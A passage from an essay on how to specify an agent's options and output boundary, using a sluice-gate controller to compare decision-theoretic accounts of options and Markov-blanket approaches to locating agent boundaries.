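The result depends on how one describes *X*. *Objects of Choice* (Schwarz, 2020) describes a walker who finds a shrub whose berries may be blueberries or poisonous tutsan berries. Suppose she is 90% sure they are tutsan berries, and that eating a blueberry has a utility of 5 for her and being poisoned has a utility of −100. Eating a berry from the shrub then has an expected utility of 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (−100) = −89.5. But eating a blueberry from the shrub has an expected utility of 5, because blueberries are not poisonous. If the second description is on her list, she should eat, according to the theory.

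"Open the gate" has the same fault, which is why the stalling motor did not lower that action's value earlier. The owners can replace this description with "send a 1", which can be true whether or not the gate moves. But "send a 1" still entails that the power supply is working, and it might have failed. They can then weaken the description again, to "decide to send a 1".

Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, examines whether this retreat ever ends. He calls an action infallibly performable if the agent is certain to be able to try it and certain to succeed if she tries. Moving a finger is not infallibly performable. Suppose somebody offers you ten dollars to wiggle your left index finger in ten minutes, or a hundred to wiggle your right one, which is paralysed now but may recover. If the options are the movements, the theory prescribes choosing the right finger however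 unlikely it is to recover. If the options are tryings, it prescribes choosing the right finger only if the chance of recovery is above one in ten, which is sensible.

But people can't always try. Pollock imagines showing you a wooden block, burning it in an incinerator, and then asking you to paint it red. Nothing you could do would count as trying, because you believe the block is gone. You would be equally unable to try even if the burning had been a trick and the block were safe in a drawer.

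Pollock thinks an agent can't always be sure of deciding, either. An addicted smoker may be unable to decide to stop. Decisions also have effects of their own, so the value of deciding to do something can differ from the value of doing it. Pollock's deciding to run for Congress might make his wife angry, even if she would be excited once he was running. He concludes that no action is infallibly performable.

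His solution is to keep ordinary actions on the list and evaluate them differently. For an action *A*, he multiplies the probability that the agent can try *A* by what trying would add:

$$P(\text{can try } A) \times [EV(\text{try } A) - EV(\text{nil} \mid \text{can try } A)].$$

*EV* is expected value, and *nil* means doing none of the alternatives. Suppose you will get ten dollars whatever happens. Action *A* would bring ten more, but there is only a 50% chance that you will be able to try it. Action *B* would bring one more, and you are certain to be able to try it. The formula gives *A* a score of 0.5 × (20 − 10) = 5 and *B* a score of 1 × (11 − 10) = 1, so you should choose *A*. If you instead multiplied each total by the chance of being able to try the action, *B* would score 11 and *A* only 10.

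With Pollock's formula, the owners could keep "open the gate" on their list. But each owner would need to estimate how likely the machine is to be able to try and what would happen if it tried, and those estimates come from a world model. The list would also refer to a gate, so it would work only for people whose ontologies include gates.

### What an agent can make true

Richard Jeffrey, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), defines options without mentioning bodies. A proposition is a claim that is true in some possible worlds and false in others. For Jeffrey, an act is a proposition that the agent can make true if he pleases. Leonard Savage had earlier modelled acts as functions from states of nature to outcomes, much as Alexei's video game is a function from button presses to pixels. Jeffrey objected that a human agent is part of nature, so his acts belong among the states of nature.

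The "power" in this definition need not involve free will. As Schwarz explains in *Objects of Choice*, someone who has fallen out of a helicopter will hit the ground whatever she wants, but which way a hiker turns at a junction depends on her beliefs and desires. A robot can have choices in this sense even if an engineer can predict all of them.

An agent can make many propositions true at once, such as that she raises a hand, that she raises her left hand, and that she raises it quickly. David Lewis (1981) counts only the most detailed propositions she can make true as her options. These options form a partition, which means that exactly one of them is true in any possible world. She can make any of them true at will, but she can't make true any proposition that is more specific than one of them.

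Schwarz shows in the blog post *What are our options?* that this fails. Suppose I can raise my hand at will. Julius Caesar crossed the Rubicon, so by raising my hand I also make it true that I raise my hand and Caesar crossed the Rubicon. That proposition is more specific than the first, so by Lewis's definition the first is not an option. The same reasoning works for every proposition I can make true, so all my options would entail that Caesar crossed the Rubicon. They would then not form a partition, because none would be true in a world where he did not cross.

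Schwarz argues against requiring that I make a causal difference to both parts of a conjunction in order to make it true. This requirement would rule out the Caesar example, since I did nothing about Caesar. But "I raise my hand" is itself equivalent to the conjunction of "I have a hand" and "if I have a hand, I raise it". I make no difference to the first part, so under this requirement I couldn't raise my hand either.

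Schwarz thinks the underlying fault in Lewis's definition is that it ignores what the agent believes. If I were certain about Caesar, it would do no harm for all my options to mention him. In the post, Schwarz therefore proposes that no option may entail anything that the agent neither controls nor is certain of. He withdraws this proposal in *What are our options? (again)* after considering Bob, who is looking at a button that he correctly suspects is a light switch. Bob's options ought to be pressing the button and not pressing it, but Schwarz worries that his rule would equally allow the odd option of pressing it if and only if it is a light switch.

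The rule seems to have the opposite fault of being too strict. "Either Bob presses the button or it is a light switch" is true whatever Bob does, because the button is a light switch. Bob isn't certain of this statement, and "Bob presses the button" entails it, so the rule excludes pressing from his options. It also excludes not pressing, which entails "either Bob does not press the button or it is a light switch", and it excludes the curious option for the same reason. Whether the rule is too lax or too strict, it doesn't explain why the world should be divided according to whether Bob presses the button.

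### Hedden's hiker

Schwarz compares Bob with Jane, a hiker invented by Brian Hedden. Jane reaches a fast creek that comes up to mid-thigh. She is able to ford it, and of the things she can do, fording it has the highest expected utility. But she seriously doubts that she can get across. Hedden thinks the fact that she would succeed doesn't mean she ought to try, because she doesn't know it.

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, is concerned with a sense of "ought" that depends on what the agent believes. If you give a friend with a headache some pills that you justifiably take for painkillers, you do what you ought in this sense, even if they are really rat poison. He wants this "ought" to guide people, to settle when they deserve criticism, and to predict what a rational person will do. For that, he argues, options must meet three constraints:

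1. The agent is able to do whatever is an option for her.
2. She believes that she is able to do it.
3. Her options depend only on her beliefs and desires, so anyone with the same beliefs and desires has the same options.

The third constraint, that people in the same state of mind have the same options, is the least obvious. Suppose Jane has a twin in the same state of mind, at another creek, who is too weak to cross. If fording is an option only for Jane and both women go home, Jane deserves criticism for passing up her best option and her twin doesn't, although they thought and did the same things. A theory that gives them different options would also predict that Jane will cross and her twin will turn back, but we would expect them to behave alike.

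Listing what an agent can actually do breaks the third constraint, and listing what she believes she can do breaks the first. Listing what she knows she can do also breaks the third, because knowledge requires a belief to be true, and her beliefs and desires don't settle that. Hedden concludes that an agent's options are the decisions she can make at that moment. Jane and her twin can both decide to ford the creek, and the water affects only what happens next. He suggests that the decisions a person can make depend only on her beliefs. On one such account, she can decide to do something unless she believes she would fail to do it if she decided to.

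The equivalent for the machine would be to list "select 1" and "select 0" as events inside the controller. The two owners could then agree on the options even if they disagreed about everything from the wire to the aquifer. This is the most promising list so far, provided that a machine's selections depend on nothing outside the machine.

### A device that blocks decisions

Suppose an earlier owner of the controller left a small circuit in it. The circuit monitors the processor and restarts the program whenever the program is about to select 1. The program has no record of this circuit. The machine can select 1 without the circuit but not with it, and its stored beliefs and goals are the same in both cases.

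Harry Frankfurt introduced such devices in 1969, and in the usual version a demon watches a person's brain. Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, uses them against Hedden. If a demon would block a decision, then by the first constraint the decision is not an option. But the person's mental state doesn't determine whether a demon is present, so the third constraint fails. Koon weakens that constraint to let options depend on the agent's whole internal mental state, but the objection still holds.

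Koon then shows that the two constraints conflict even without demons:

1. For any agent at any moment, there could be a second agent in exactly the same mental state who ceases to exist immediately afterwards, for example because a bus hits her.
2. Carrying out an option takes time, even if the option is only a decision, so the second agent can't carry out any.
3. By the first constraint, the second agent has no options.
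4. By the third constraint, agents in the same mental state have the same options, so the first agent has none either.

Since the first agent could be anyone, nobody would ever have any options. Koon considers the constraint on ability essential, because without it a theory could imply that people are to blame for failing to cure cancer. He therefore rejects the third constraint.

Hedden replied in 2012 that the demands of rationality don't apply to someone whom a demon is watching in this way. Koon answers with a gambler who can invest his savings, buy lottery tickets or jump into a woodchipper. A guardian angel would stop him from deciding to jump, but doesn't care about his money. He never considers jumping, so the angel does nothing. He buys the tickets, and it seems fair to say that he should have invested.

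In 2015 Hedden narrowed his reply to cases in which the demon would block the option that looks best to the agent. Koon replaces the angel with an imp who would stop the gambler only from investing. By Hedden's reply, the gambler's choice would then be neither rational nor irrational, but he would still be foolish to choose the woodchipper over the tickets.

Hedden also holds, in another context, that ideally rational agents would need no time to make up their minds. Koon replies that this doesn't help, because his argument concludes that agents who do need time have no options at all, not that they fall short of an ideal.

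A defender of Hedden might instead object to the second step, arguing that the woman in front of the bus is able to decide to go home and the bus merely interferes. On this reading, an agent is able to do whatever she would do if nothing interfered. But the defender then has to say what counts as interference. If the bus does, it isn't clear why the creek doesn't, and Jane's twin could say that she too is able to cross. Treating the two cases differently requires a boundary between the agent's own limitations and the obstacles around her, which the list of options was supposed to supply.

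Koon accepts that options depend on the world, so an agent can be wrong about which ones she has. Since decisions then have no special status, he sees no reason to prefer them to movements. He starts from the smallest units an agent can consciously control, usually single muscles or mental faculties. Each combination of settings that the agent can perform across all these units counts as one option. He admits that this produces an enormous number of options. A body with ten units and ten settings per unit would have up to ten billion. The gate machine has one unit with two settings, so its list would be short. But to write it, the owners would have to know what the controller can control, including whether anybody has left a circuit inside.

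### Labels that describe nothing

Schwarz thinks Hedden was close, and that the trouble comes from trying to describe the decisions. In *Objects of Choice* he borrows Jeffrey's case of a marksman aiming at a distant target. The marksman adapts his posture to the wind and his rifle so finely that he is in effect choosing among thousands of positions, and the list of options should contain a separate item for each. "Decide to shoot at the target" doesn't distinguish them. "Decide to hold the rifle at angles α, β and γ" would, but the marksman has no idea which such decision he is making. If someone offered him a prize for choosing one particular set of angles, he wouldn't be irrational for failing to win it, but he would be if choosing those angles, under that description, were one of his options.

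Tryings and intentions have the same difficulty, because people describe them by what the agent is trying or intending to do, and that description is too coarse or too fine. An agent also cannot be absolutely certain of them, since she may wonder whether she has really decided, or whether she has the willpower to decide.

Jeffrey had proposed a second account, in which an option is a set of probabilities instead of a proposition. A robot that sends its motors a certain signal might be choosing to move left with probability 0.8 and stay put with probability 0.2. Schwarz likes this account, but asks how the robot would find out that it has this option. If the robot learns that the floor is slippery, the probabilities might change to 0.5 and 0.5. To work out the new probabilities, it needs a way to represent the signal separately from its effects.

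He therefore adds new elements to the things an agent assigns probabilities to. He assumes that beliefs and desires affect behaviour through a control state *X*, which starts a movement or some other change. For each control state he introduces an element *X\**, and these elements are the agent's options. *X\** could be an arbitrary tag. It doesn't mean "I decide to raise my arm" or describe a nerve signal. If the agent chooses *X\**, a reliable mechanism brings about *X*, and the agent becomes certain of *X\**.

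This adds a dimension to the space of possibilities. Suppose the gate machine has beliefs only about whether the gate will be open or shut at noon. The original space contains two possibilities, and adding the tags 0\* and 1\* makes four: open with 0\*, open with 1\*, shut with 0\*, and shut with 1\*. None of the four is contradictory, so choosing 1\* rules out nothing about the gate. The machine can still have a credence of 0.9 that the gate will be open given 1\*, so 1\* is worth 9, as sending the code was earlier.

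The marksman can have thousands of tags, which exclude one another without entailing anything about the wind or his joints. He can also be certain which tag he chose, because a tag isn't a way the world might be. Schwarz's options differ in this respect from actions conceived as values of a computation, since an agent can have true or false beliefs about those values.

Koon's demons are still a problem. If a demon would prevent the control state for 1\*, the machine still has that tag among its options but can't act on it. Schwarz admits that such cases may be counterexamples, but sets them aside by restricting decision theory to agents with full control over their decisions. In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz adds that an agent would gain little from being able to doubt its own tags. If it suspected that a demon would stop it from choosing 1\*, one might advise it to try to choose 1\*,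 but the demon might stop that too, and another layer of options would have the same problem. This is a good reason for a designer to leave the doubt out, but it doesn't show that the machine can always do what it selects.

### How a tag gets connected to a gate

Schwarz's tags can be written down without a world model. On their own, they mean no more than the numbered outputs that Block attributed to the economy of Bolivia, and they avoid his objection only because a mechanism connects each tag to a particular control state. A tag is useful only if it has two such connections, one to something the machine physically does and one to what happens afterwards.

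The second connection consists of conditional probabilities, which an agent can learn by trial and error. Schwarz suggests that a robot might choose tags at random early on and watch what follows. Suppose the gate machine chooses 1\* twenty times and the gate opens eighteen times. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of success on the next attempt, adds one to the successes and two to the trials, which gives 19/22, or about 0.86. If someone then swaps the leads on the motor and the gate opens only twice in the next twenty attempts, the estimate falls to 21/42, or 0.5. The tag hasn't changed, and with more experience the machine will learn that 1\* now usually leaves the gate shut.

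To do this, the machine must be able to recognise an open gate and must expect past regularities to continue, so it needs an ontology and some assumptions about how the world changes. But these are part of the beliefs about the tag, and the same tag can appear in different sets of beliefs. For example, a model containing an aquifer and a model containing a spring could each give probabilities conditional on 1\*.

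Schwarz would give the machine in these models beliefs about what its tags lead to, but not about what causes them. In his example, Jack can take a bus for £2 or hire a limousine for £2,000. He would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but that is no reason to hire it. A machine that reasoned backwards from its choices to their causes could mistake it for one. Schwarz grants that real choices have causes, and calls the uncaused choices in these models a fiction.

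The connection between the tag and the wire is different, because the machine doesn't have to know about it. Schwarz imagines a robot in which choosing one tag activates a red wire and choosing another activates a blue one. The robot may know nothing about wires, but it acts successfully as long as the mechanism its builder installed activates the right one. *Objects of Choice* assumes that this mechanism is reliable. In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz says the design can cope if a tag sometimes fails to activate its wire, for example because the battery is low, since the robot can learn about such failures too.

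The owners can't leave the wire to the mechanism in this way, because they are outside the machine and the tag 1\* means nothing to them until somebody tells them which voltage goes with it. If a repairman rewired the controller so that choosing 1\* put 0 volts on the wire and choosing 0\* put 12, the machine would still be right about which tag it had chosen, and would gradually learn the new effects. The owners, who had written down that 12 volts means 1, would have a false belief about the wire.

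## Finding the boundary in statistics: Markov blankets

The owners could work out where the output is from records, instead of writing down once which voltage goes with which label. Suppose they log everything they can measure about the machine for several years, then hire a statistician who knows nothing about sluice gates to find where the machine ends and the valley begins. If she can do this from the numbers alone, neither owner has to contribute a world model, and she can repeat the analysis whenever a repairman changes the wiring.

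The Markov blanket is the tool people most often propose for this. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in 1988 as an aid to calculation, because someone predicting one variable in a large network can ignore everything beyond its blanket. Others have since used it more ambitiously, to find the edges of organisms, minds and agents.

### Two blankets for one machine

Two variables *x* and *z* are conditionally independent given *b* if anyone who knows *b* learns nothing more about *z* by finding out *x*. In symbols,

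$$p(x, z \mid b) = p(x \mid b)\, p(z \mid b).$$

The same formula applies to groups of variables. If *z* contains all the variables inside a boundary, *x* contains all those outside it, and the formula holds, then *b* is a Markov blanket between *z* and *x*.

Suppose the log has four columns, each with a 0 or a 1 for every night: the code the controller selected, the state of the wire, the direction the motor turned, and the position of the gate. The controller selects 0 and 1 equally often. Each of the three links between neighbours flips the bit 10% of the time, whatever the other links do. (This is a terrible machine, but it keeps the arithmetic short.) The gate matches the code if no link flips the bit or if exactly two do, which has a probability of

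$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9 \times 0.1^2 = 0.756.$$

Independent coin tosses would match 50% of the time, so the statistician can see that the controller and the gate are correlated.

She then looks only at the nights when the wire carried a 1. The code was 1 on 90% of those nights, and the gate was open on 82%. If the two are independent on these nights, the code should be 1 and the gate open on 0.9 × 0.82 = 73.8% of them, which is what she finds. Once she knows the state of the wire, also knowing the code doesn't help her predict the gate, so the wire is a blanket between them. The motor passes the same test. On nights when it turned in the opening direction, the code was 1 on 82%, the gate was open on 90%, and both were true on 73.8%, again the product of the two. If the output is whatever screens off the controller from the gate, it could be the wire or the motor, and she can't tell which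 from her table.

The statistician can use Pearl's recipe for finding a blanket only after somebody has told her whether the wire is part of the machine. The recipe starts from a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run to each variable from its parents, the variables it directly depends on. A variable's blanket consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. The controller's only child is the wire, so its blanket includes the wire. If she treats the controller and the wire as a single unit, the blanket includes the motor instead.

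She can't tell from the table which end of the chain is the controller, either. A gate that picked random bits and passed them back through the motor and the wire, with the same 10% error rate, would produce the same table. From the agreement rates (90% between neighbours, 82% across two links, 75.6% across three), she can work out the order of the four parts but not the direction in which the signal travels. If no link ever failed, all four columns would be identical, and she couldn't work out the order either.

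### Sensory and active states

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has tried to get inputs and outputs from the blanket as well. His free-energy principle describes anything that persists, from a cell to a person, as if it acted to keep its sensations unsurprising. He uses a Markov blanket as the boundary between the thing and its surroundings. He divides the blanket into sensory states, which the outside influences, and active states, which it doesn't. The inside influences the active states, which in turn influence the outside. The active states would then be the agent's output channel, without anyone having to stipulate it.

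In a 2013 paper, Friston illustrated this with a simulated soup of particles in a viscous fluid. The particles exert short-range Newtonian and electrochemical forces on one another, except that a third of them can't affect others electrochemically. Once the soup had settled, he recorded which particles influenced which, labelled the eight most densely connected ones as internal, and followed the connections outwards to find their blanket. On a plot of the soup, the blanket surrounds the eight particles like a cell membrane.

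*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, argues that this result is less impressive than it looks. When particles are packed tightly and interact only at short range, those that interact with a cluster will naturally lie around it. Friston also counted only the electrochemical influences, ignoring the Newtonian ones without justification, and decided in advance how many particles would be internal. A different choice would have given a different membrane. The paper makes the same point with an abstract network of twenty variables, where calling a different variable internal moves the blanket.

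Even when the owners agree on what is inside, it can be hard to say which part of the blanket is active. Suppose they agree that the controller and its power supply are inside and the motor is outside. With the 1-ohm supply, a stalled motor lowers the voltage on the wire. The wire is then a sensory state by Friston's definition, because the outside influences it, and the machine has an input where the owners expected an output. With the 0.01-ohm supply, the voltage barely moves, but the wire counts as active only if someone decides that the change is small enough to ignore.

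The children's other parents, or co-parents, are a further problem. Suppose a stranger connects a second controller to the wire, which now carries a 1 if either controller sends one. Each sends a 1 half the time. If the wire carries a 1, the chance that the first controller sent a 1 is two in three. If we also know that the second sent a 0, the first must have sent a 1, and if the second sent a 1, the chance falls to one half. So the wire alone no longer screens off the first controller, and the second has to go into the first's blanket. But it would be odd to call a stranger's controller one of the machine's outputs or sensors.

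In a medical version of this from Bruineberg and colleagues, a doctor taps a patient's knee with a hammer, and the leg kicks. The spinal neurons that cause the kick also respond to commands from the patient's cortex. If the cortical command is the internal state, the spinal neurons are its child and the hammer is a co-parent, so the hammer is in the patient's blanket. Treating the spinal neurons as internal and the leg's movement as active doesn't help, because someone else could push the leg. Some writers in Friston's tradition sort co-parents into sensory and active states according to whether the outside influences them, and others leave them out.

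### Edges of a model, edges of a thing

Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that people use "Markov blanket" for two different things, which they call Pearl blankets and Friston blankets. A Pearl blanket is a feature of a statistical model that is useful for calculation but isn't part of the world. A Friston blanket is supposed to be a real edge, like a cell membrane, that an organism must maintain to stay alive. The mathematics supports Pearl blankets. Inferring a Friston blanket from a Pearl blanket requires further assumptions about how the model corresponds to the system it describes, and Bruineberg and colleagues complain that writers rarely state or defend these assumptions.

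A blanket depends on the model partly because the model depends on what somebody measured. Brain scans record activity in small blocks of tissue, so no analysis of them can put a blanket around a single neuron. The landowners would have the same problem if they kept separate logs. Suppose the engineer records the code, the wire's voltage, the motor's current and the gate's position, while the farmer records the gate's position, whether her field is wet, and a light on the controller that shows the code. The voltage and the current in the engineer's log are both candidates for a blanket between the code and the gate, while the farmer's log has only the gate as a candidate between the light and the field. Neither owner has made a mistake, but each log includes only what its keeper thought worth recording, so any analysis of it starts from that owner's ontology.

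Cambridge University Press published 35 commentaries on the paper. One argues that nobody should expect a general theory of agents to supply a single boundary, and that relying on extra assumptions is neither arbitrary nor a reason to regard blankets as mere tools. This seems a fair defence of Friston, because a person, her liver and a cell in her liver all have real edges, and a theory that covered only one of them would be worse. But the defence doesn't help anyone who has to specify a single output channel. If the wire and the motor are both real edges, the owners still have to choose between them, and a second commentary says that the choice depends on the modeller's goal.

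### The spinal cord and the caterpillar

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy thinks one boundary is special. In 2016 he argued that the mind begins where the sense organs deliver their signals and ends where the brain delivers its commands for movement, mainly in the spinal cord. Once an observer knows the states at this boundary and the system's prior expectations, knowing more about the rest of the body or the world doesn't help predict the system's behavior. On this view, a person's output is a set of signals arriving in the spinal cord, and the movements of her limbs are events in her environment.

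Hohwy acknowledges that one could draw other blankets, but he prefers this one because it lasts. He describes an agent as a model that gathers evidence for its own existence by keeping its prediction errors small. Someone who shoots a tiger may briefly form, together with the gun, a larger system that reduces its errors very effectively. But he thinks the system that keeps doing this over the long run is most likely the ordinary biological organism. He also finds it unattractive to allow several overlapping boundaries, because each would count as evidence for a separate agent, so a person with a notebook would be two agents.

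Clark, in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, answers that the blankets of living things are neither unique nor stationary. Cells have blankets, organs made of cells have blankets, and so do the bacteria in the gut. Which of them matters depends on what one is trying to explain. Nor does any one of them last a lifetime. A caterpillar crawls and eats leaves, and the butterfly it becomes flies and drinks nectar, so the creature's sensors and effectors are largely replaced while the creature survives. Clark suggests thinking of an agent as a process that keeps rebuilding its boundaries. (He uses this to defend the view that tools can become parts of a mind.)

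Clark also describes an experiment by Havas and colleagues (2010), who used Botox to stiffen people's faces and found that they then took longer to read emotional sentences, such as one about a close friend going to hospital. Moving the face seems to help the reader understand the sentence. One could say that the face is part of the reader's thinking, or that the brain sends an output to the face and gets an input back. Clark points out that asking whether the face lies inside the mind's blanket only restates the question, because there are blankets on both sides of the face.

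Clark has the stronger mathematical case. In *How to determine the boundaries of the mind*, Kirchhoff and Kiverstein (2019) use the same formalism as Hohwy but conclude that the boundary is nested and sometimes extends beyond the individual. Hohwy's appeal to the long run does at least provide a rule for choosing a boundary, which the formula for conditional independence doesn't. To apply that rule, the owners would have to predict which part of their machine will last. They might well place the boundary at the gate, since controllers, wires and motors wear out sooner.

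### A machine on wheels

So far the statistician's data has included a column headed "wire". A physical description of the valley would instead list the contents of small regions of space at particular times, and the wire would be wherever certain regions contained copper. This difference doesn't matter while the machine stays in place.

In 2023 Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, published an argument he credits to Sam Eisenstat against using Markov blankets as agent boundaries. A blanket in a Bayesian network is a fixed set of variables. If the variables describe regions of space and time, no fixed set can surround an agent whose path depends on what it meets. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* gives the example of a grasshopper that hops one of two ways depending on a stimulus. A set of regions that covers both paths includes empty air, and a set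 that stops before the hop leaves out the grasshopper from then on.

Suppose the owners put their controller on a cart so that it can serve two gates, and each morning the cart drives to whichever field is drier. The physical log has one column for the noon voltage at the north gatepost and another for the noon voltage at the south gatepost. If the statistician includes both columns in the blanket, then on any given day one of them describes an empty gatepost. If she includes neither, she loses the output.

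Whether a set of variables is a blanket depends on the probabilities of all possible days, so looking up where the cart went on one day doesn't help. If someone already knew everything about that day, any set of variables would count as a blanket, because there would be nothing left to learn. A cart that followed a timetable would cause no difficulty, because the modeller could choose the right region for each hour in advance. The argument applies only to things that respond to their surroundings, but that includes almost everything people want to call an agent.

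Demski considered solving this by having the modeller start with a variable for "the agent at noon, wherever it is". But she can define that variable only if her model already contains the agent as a single object, and then she doesn't need a Markov blanket to find it.

John Wentworth, another researcher who works on blankets, replied that Demski's notion was too narrow. A blanket can be any random variable that makes the two sides independent, including one calculated from many physical quantities, rather than only a set of nodes in a network. For the cart, the variable could be "the voltage at the north gatepost if the cart is there, and otherwise the voltage at the south gatepost". This variable tracks the cart as it moves, and it screens off the controller from the gates just as well as the old wire did.

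Wentworth then raised a difficulty for his own reply. Defining such a variable requires knowing which function of the physical quantities to use, and anyone who knows that seems to know already where the agent is. He concluded only that the simplest version of the idea lacks something about the agent's location, and he did not give up the claim that boundaries are blankets. Demski thought Wentworth had conceded too much, because somebody can know that the temperature and light at an animal's skin form a blanket without knowing where the skin is. Similarly, the farmer can know that the voltage on the cart's wire screens off the controller without knowing which field the cart is in today. But she has to know what the cart and the wire are, and the physical log contains neither.

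Demski changed his mind in part, and *Criticism of Markov blankets* now marks his argument as no longer endorsed. According to Demski, Eisenstat was somewhat satisfied too. They still worried about the direction of causation. The arrows in a causal network show which way influence runs, so a blanket made of its nodes can have an inward and an outward part. A variable calculated from hundreds of regions isn't a node and has no arrows of its own, so it may separate the inside from the outside perfectly without showing which part is input and which is output. The four-column table shows how serious this is, since it fits equally well whether the controller works the gate or the gate works the controller.

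### Outputs as summaries

One participant in that discussion suggested recovering the arrows by building a simpler causal model on top of the physical one. Each state of the physical model would correspond to a state of the simpler model, and each possible change to one to a change in the other. The cart's wire could then be a single node with arrows, even though it was a complicated function of the physical regions.

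Wentworth had earlier proposed something similar. He argued that no line between agent and environment exists in a sufficiently detailed model, and that the line appears only when the model leaves out detail. For example, when a laptop runs a two-line program that sets *x* to 12 and prints 5*x* + 3, voltages change in a vast number of transistors. Almost none of this detail reaches someone across the room, who sees only the number 63 on the screen. Wentworth defines the laptop's output as the summary of its state that is relevant to things far away, and its input as the summary of faraway things that is relevant to the laptop.

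In Soares's Heating Up game, the labels P and X leave out the agent's heat. Under this definition, the summary would include the heat, because the box contains a thermometer and so the heat matters outside the agent. Programmers would call this a leaky abstraction, since something other than the intended output gets out. The proposal also explains why people rarely argue about the outputs of a well-made computer. Its engineers worked hard to ensure that very little gets out except what the program prints.

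But the machine's output depends on the observer, and Wentworth says that "far away" has to be adjusted for sensitive instruments. Someone with a good enough antenna can pick up signals from the wire without touching it, so for her the output includes more than the position of the gate. To find the boundary, the owners would have to know what instruments there are in the valley. Wentworth also offers a test from the agent's side, in which an agent's outputs are whatever it assumes it controls when it plans, as a driver may treat the car as part of herself. This test is more precise, but it takes the boundary from the agent's own model of the world.

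### Measuring leaks

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Andrew Critch accepts that real boundaries leak and measures how much. He divides the complete state of the world into four parts. *V* is the interior of a living system, which he calls its viscera, and *E* is its environment. The other two parts are boundaries between them. The viscera mainly control the active boundary *A*, and the environment mainly controls the passive boundary *P*. The parts needn't be separate regions of space, so *A* can be a calculated variable like the voltage on the cart's wire. Critch calls the pair *A* and *P* an approximate directed Markov blanket.

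His measure uses mutual information, written *I*, which is the average number of bits that someone learns about one thing by finding out another. Infiltration is the information that gets from the environment into the viscera or the active boundary without passing through the passive boundary:

$$\text{Infiltration} = \operatorname{Agg}_t \; I\big((V_{t+1}, A_{t+1});\, E_t \mid V_t, A_t, P_t\big).$$

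*Agg* combines the values for different times, for instance by averaging them. Exfiltration is the same measure in the other direction, from the viscera into the environment or the passive boundary. If both are zero, the boundary is perfect.

In the machine with the 1-ohm supply, for example, let the active boundary be the wire, which counts as a 1 above 8 volts. Let one step run from when the controller selects a code to when the voltage settles. Suppose ice stalls the motor on one night in ten, at random. When the controller sends a 0, the wire stays at 0 volts with or without ice. When it sends a 1, the wire ends up as 1 on a clear night and 0 on an icy one, so its state reveals whether there is ice, an average of 0.47 bits of information. If the controller sends a 1 half the time, the infiltration is about 0.23 bits a night. With the better supply, the wire always matches the code, so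 the infiltration is zero.

This improves on asking whether something is a blanket, because the owners could compare how much the wire and the motor each leak. Critch's use of time also answers part of Demski's worry. A log of when each part changed would show the controller changing first and the gate last, which rules out the explanation in which the gate selects the bits. That order doesn't prove the controller caused the later changes, since a barometer also falls before the rain without causing it. Critch also assumes a causal diagram instead of deriving one.

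The measure isn't enough on its own, though. If the statistician counts the entire valley as part of the machine, nothing is left outside to leak in, and the infiltration is zero. Critch avoids such cases by also requiring that the viscera and the boundary together make decisions that keep the boundary in existence. A cell does this by repairing its membrane. The sluice machine doesn't, because the owners do all its repairs, so it might have no boundary in Critch's sense. This isn't a problem for his definition, which is meant for living systems and deliberately avoids the word "agent".

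The result also depends on which histories one averages over. In a record of summer nights, the motor never freezes, so the wire with the poor supply looks like a perfect active boundary. To calculate the true figure, one needs the probabilities of everything the valley might do. Critch's definitions take these as given, since they start from a complete description of each state of the world and a rule for how one state leads to the next. Together, that description and rule are already a full world model.

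### Letting the blanket move

Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, start from recorded data instead. They work in Friston's tradition but agree with much of what his critics say. They accept that a blanket indicates only one possible way to divide a system, and that even a single particle at a single moment has a blanket. They therefore add a criterion, simplicity, to pick out the blankets that correspond to objects. A good division lets a few variables describe how the whole system changes.

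Beck and Ramstead's program takes measurements of many small elements over time. At each moment it labels every element as part of an object, the object's boundary, or the environment. Labels can change, so an object can move or exchange matter with its surroundings, but no element may pass from the object to the environment without first belonging to the boundary. The program also fits a few large-scale variables to each group, and lets the object and the environment influence each other only through the boundary. It adjusts the labels and the variables in turn until the fit stops improving. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each set of data and reported the run with the best score.

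Beck and Ramstead tested their program on Newton's cradle, a toy with five balls hanging in a row, where a ball striking one end makes a ball fly off the other. An older method that looks for a fixed blanket finds one object, centred on the middle ball, however the balls are moving. The new program usually labels the moving balls as the object, whichever side they are on, and the resting balls as the environment. The boundary then exists only for an instant, when balls collide. But the program also often labels the resting balls as the boundary, the ball on one side as the object and the ball on the other as the environment. Beck and Ramstead observe that people see the toy in both ways too. That is a success for a method meant to match human perception, but the program places the resting balls in the environment in one division and makes them the object's boundary in the other.

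In a simulation of a burning fuse, the program labelled the flame as an object and followed it along the fuse until it went out. This is a good reply to critics who said that a flame can't have a Markov blanket because its matter keeps changing. Some runs labelled the burned part of the fuse as the object instead, but they scored worse. In a simulation of particles that gather into something like a cell, Beck and Ramstead allowed for eleven objects and the program found five. Two of the five were the cell's membrane, which the program counted as one type of object before it grew rotating arms and another type afterwards.

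The program labels elements as boundary but doesn't divide the boundary into active and sensory parts, so it doesn't separate outputs from inputs. Beck and Ramstead note that if someone does divide it, its statistics yield the agent's policy, meaning the probability of each action given what the agent has observed so far. But the equations are symmetric between agent and environment, so the same statistics also yield a "policy" for the environment. In another of their tests, a point moves chaotically between two regions, and the program labels the point "object" in one region and "environment" in the other, though by symmetry it could have swapped the labels.

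The program also needs someone to choose what to measure. For the fuse, Beck and Ramstead supplied the temperature and the amounts of fuel and oxidiser at 200 points. An eighteenth-century chemist who believed that burning things release phlogiston would have chosen different measurements. Beck and Ramstead also chose how many objects to allow and how complex each could be, and they assumed that the large-scale variables change in a linear way. They claim only that the resulting labels are useful for prediction and for compressing data, not that the objects have any special metaphysical status. They add that this version can divide a system sensibly but isn't reliable for predicting what the system will do.

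The method is more promising for the landowners than this list of choices may suggest, because they can use it without agreeing about the aquifer. They only have to accept the same recordings and the same standard of simplicity, and two people with very different ontologies might both accept a film of the sluice. But the program would probably identify the gate and the water as the objects in that film, because only they move. The controller would be part of a motionless grey box, and the film would not show that it had selected a 1.

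## Finding the boundary by intervention, or choosing it

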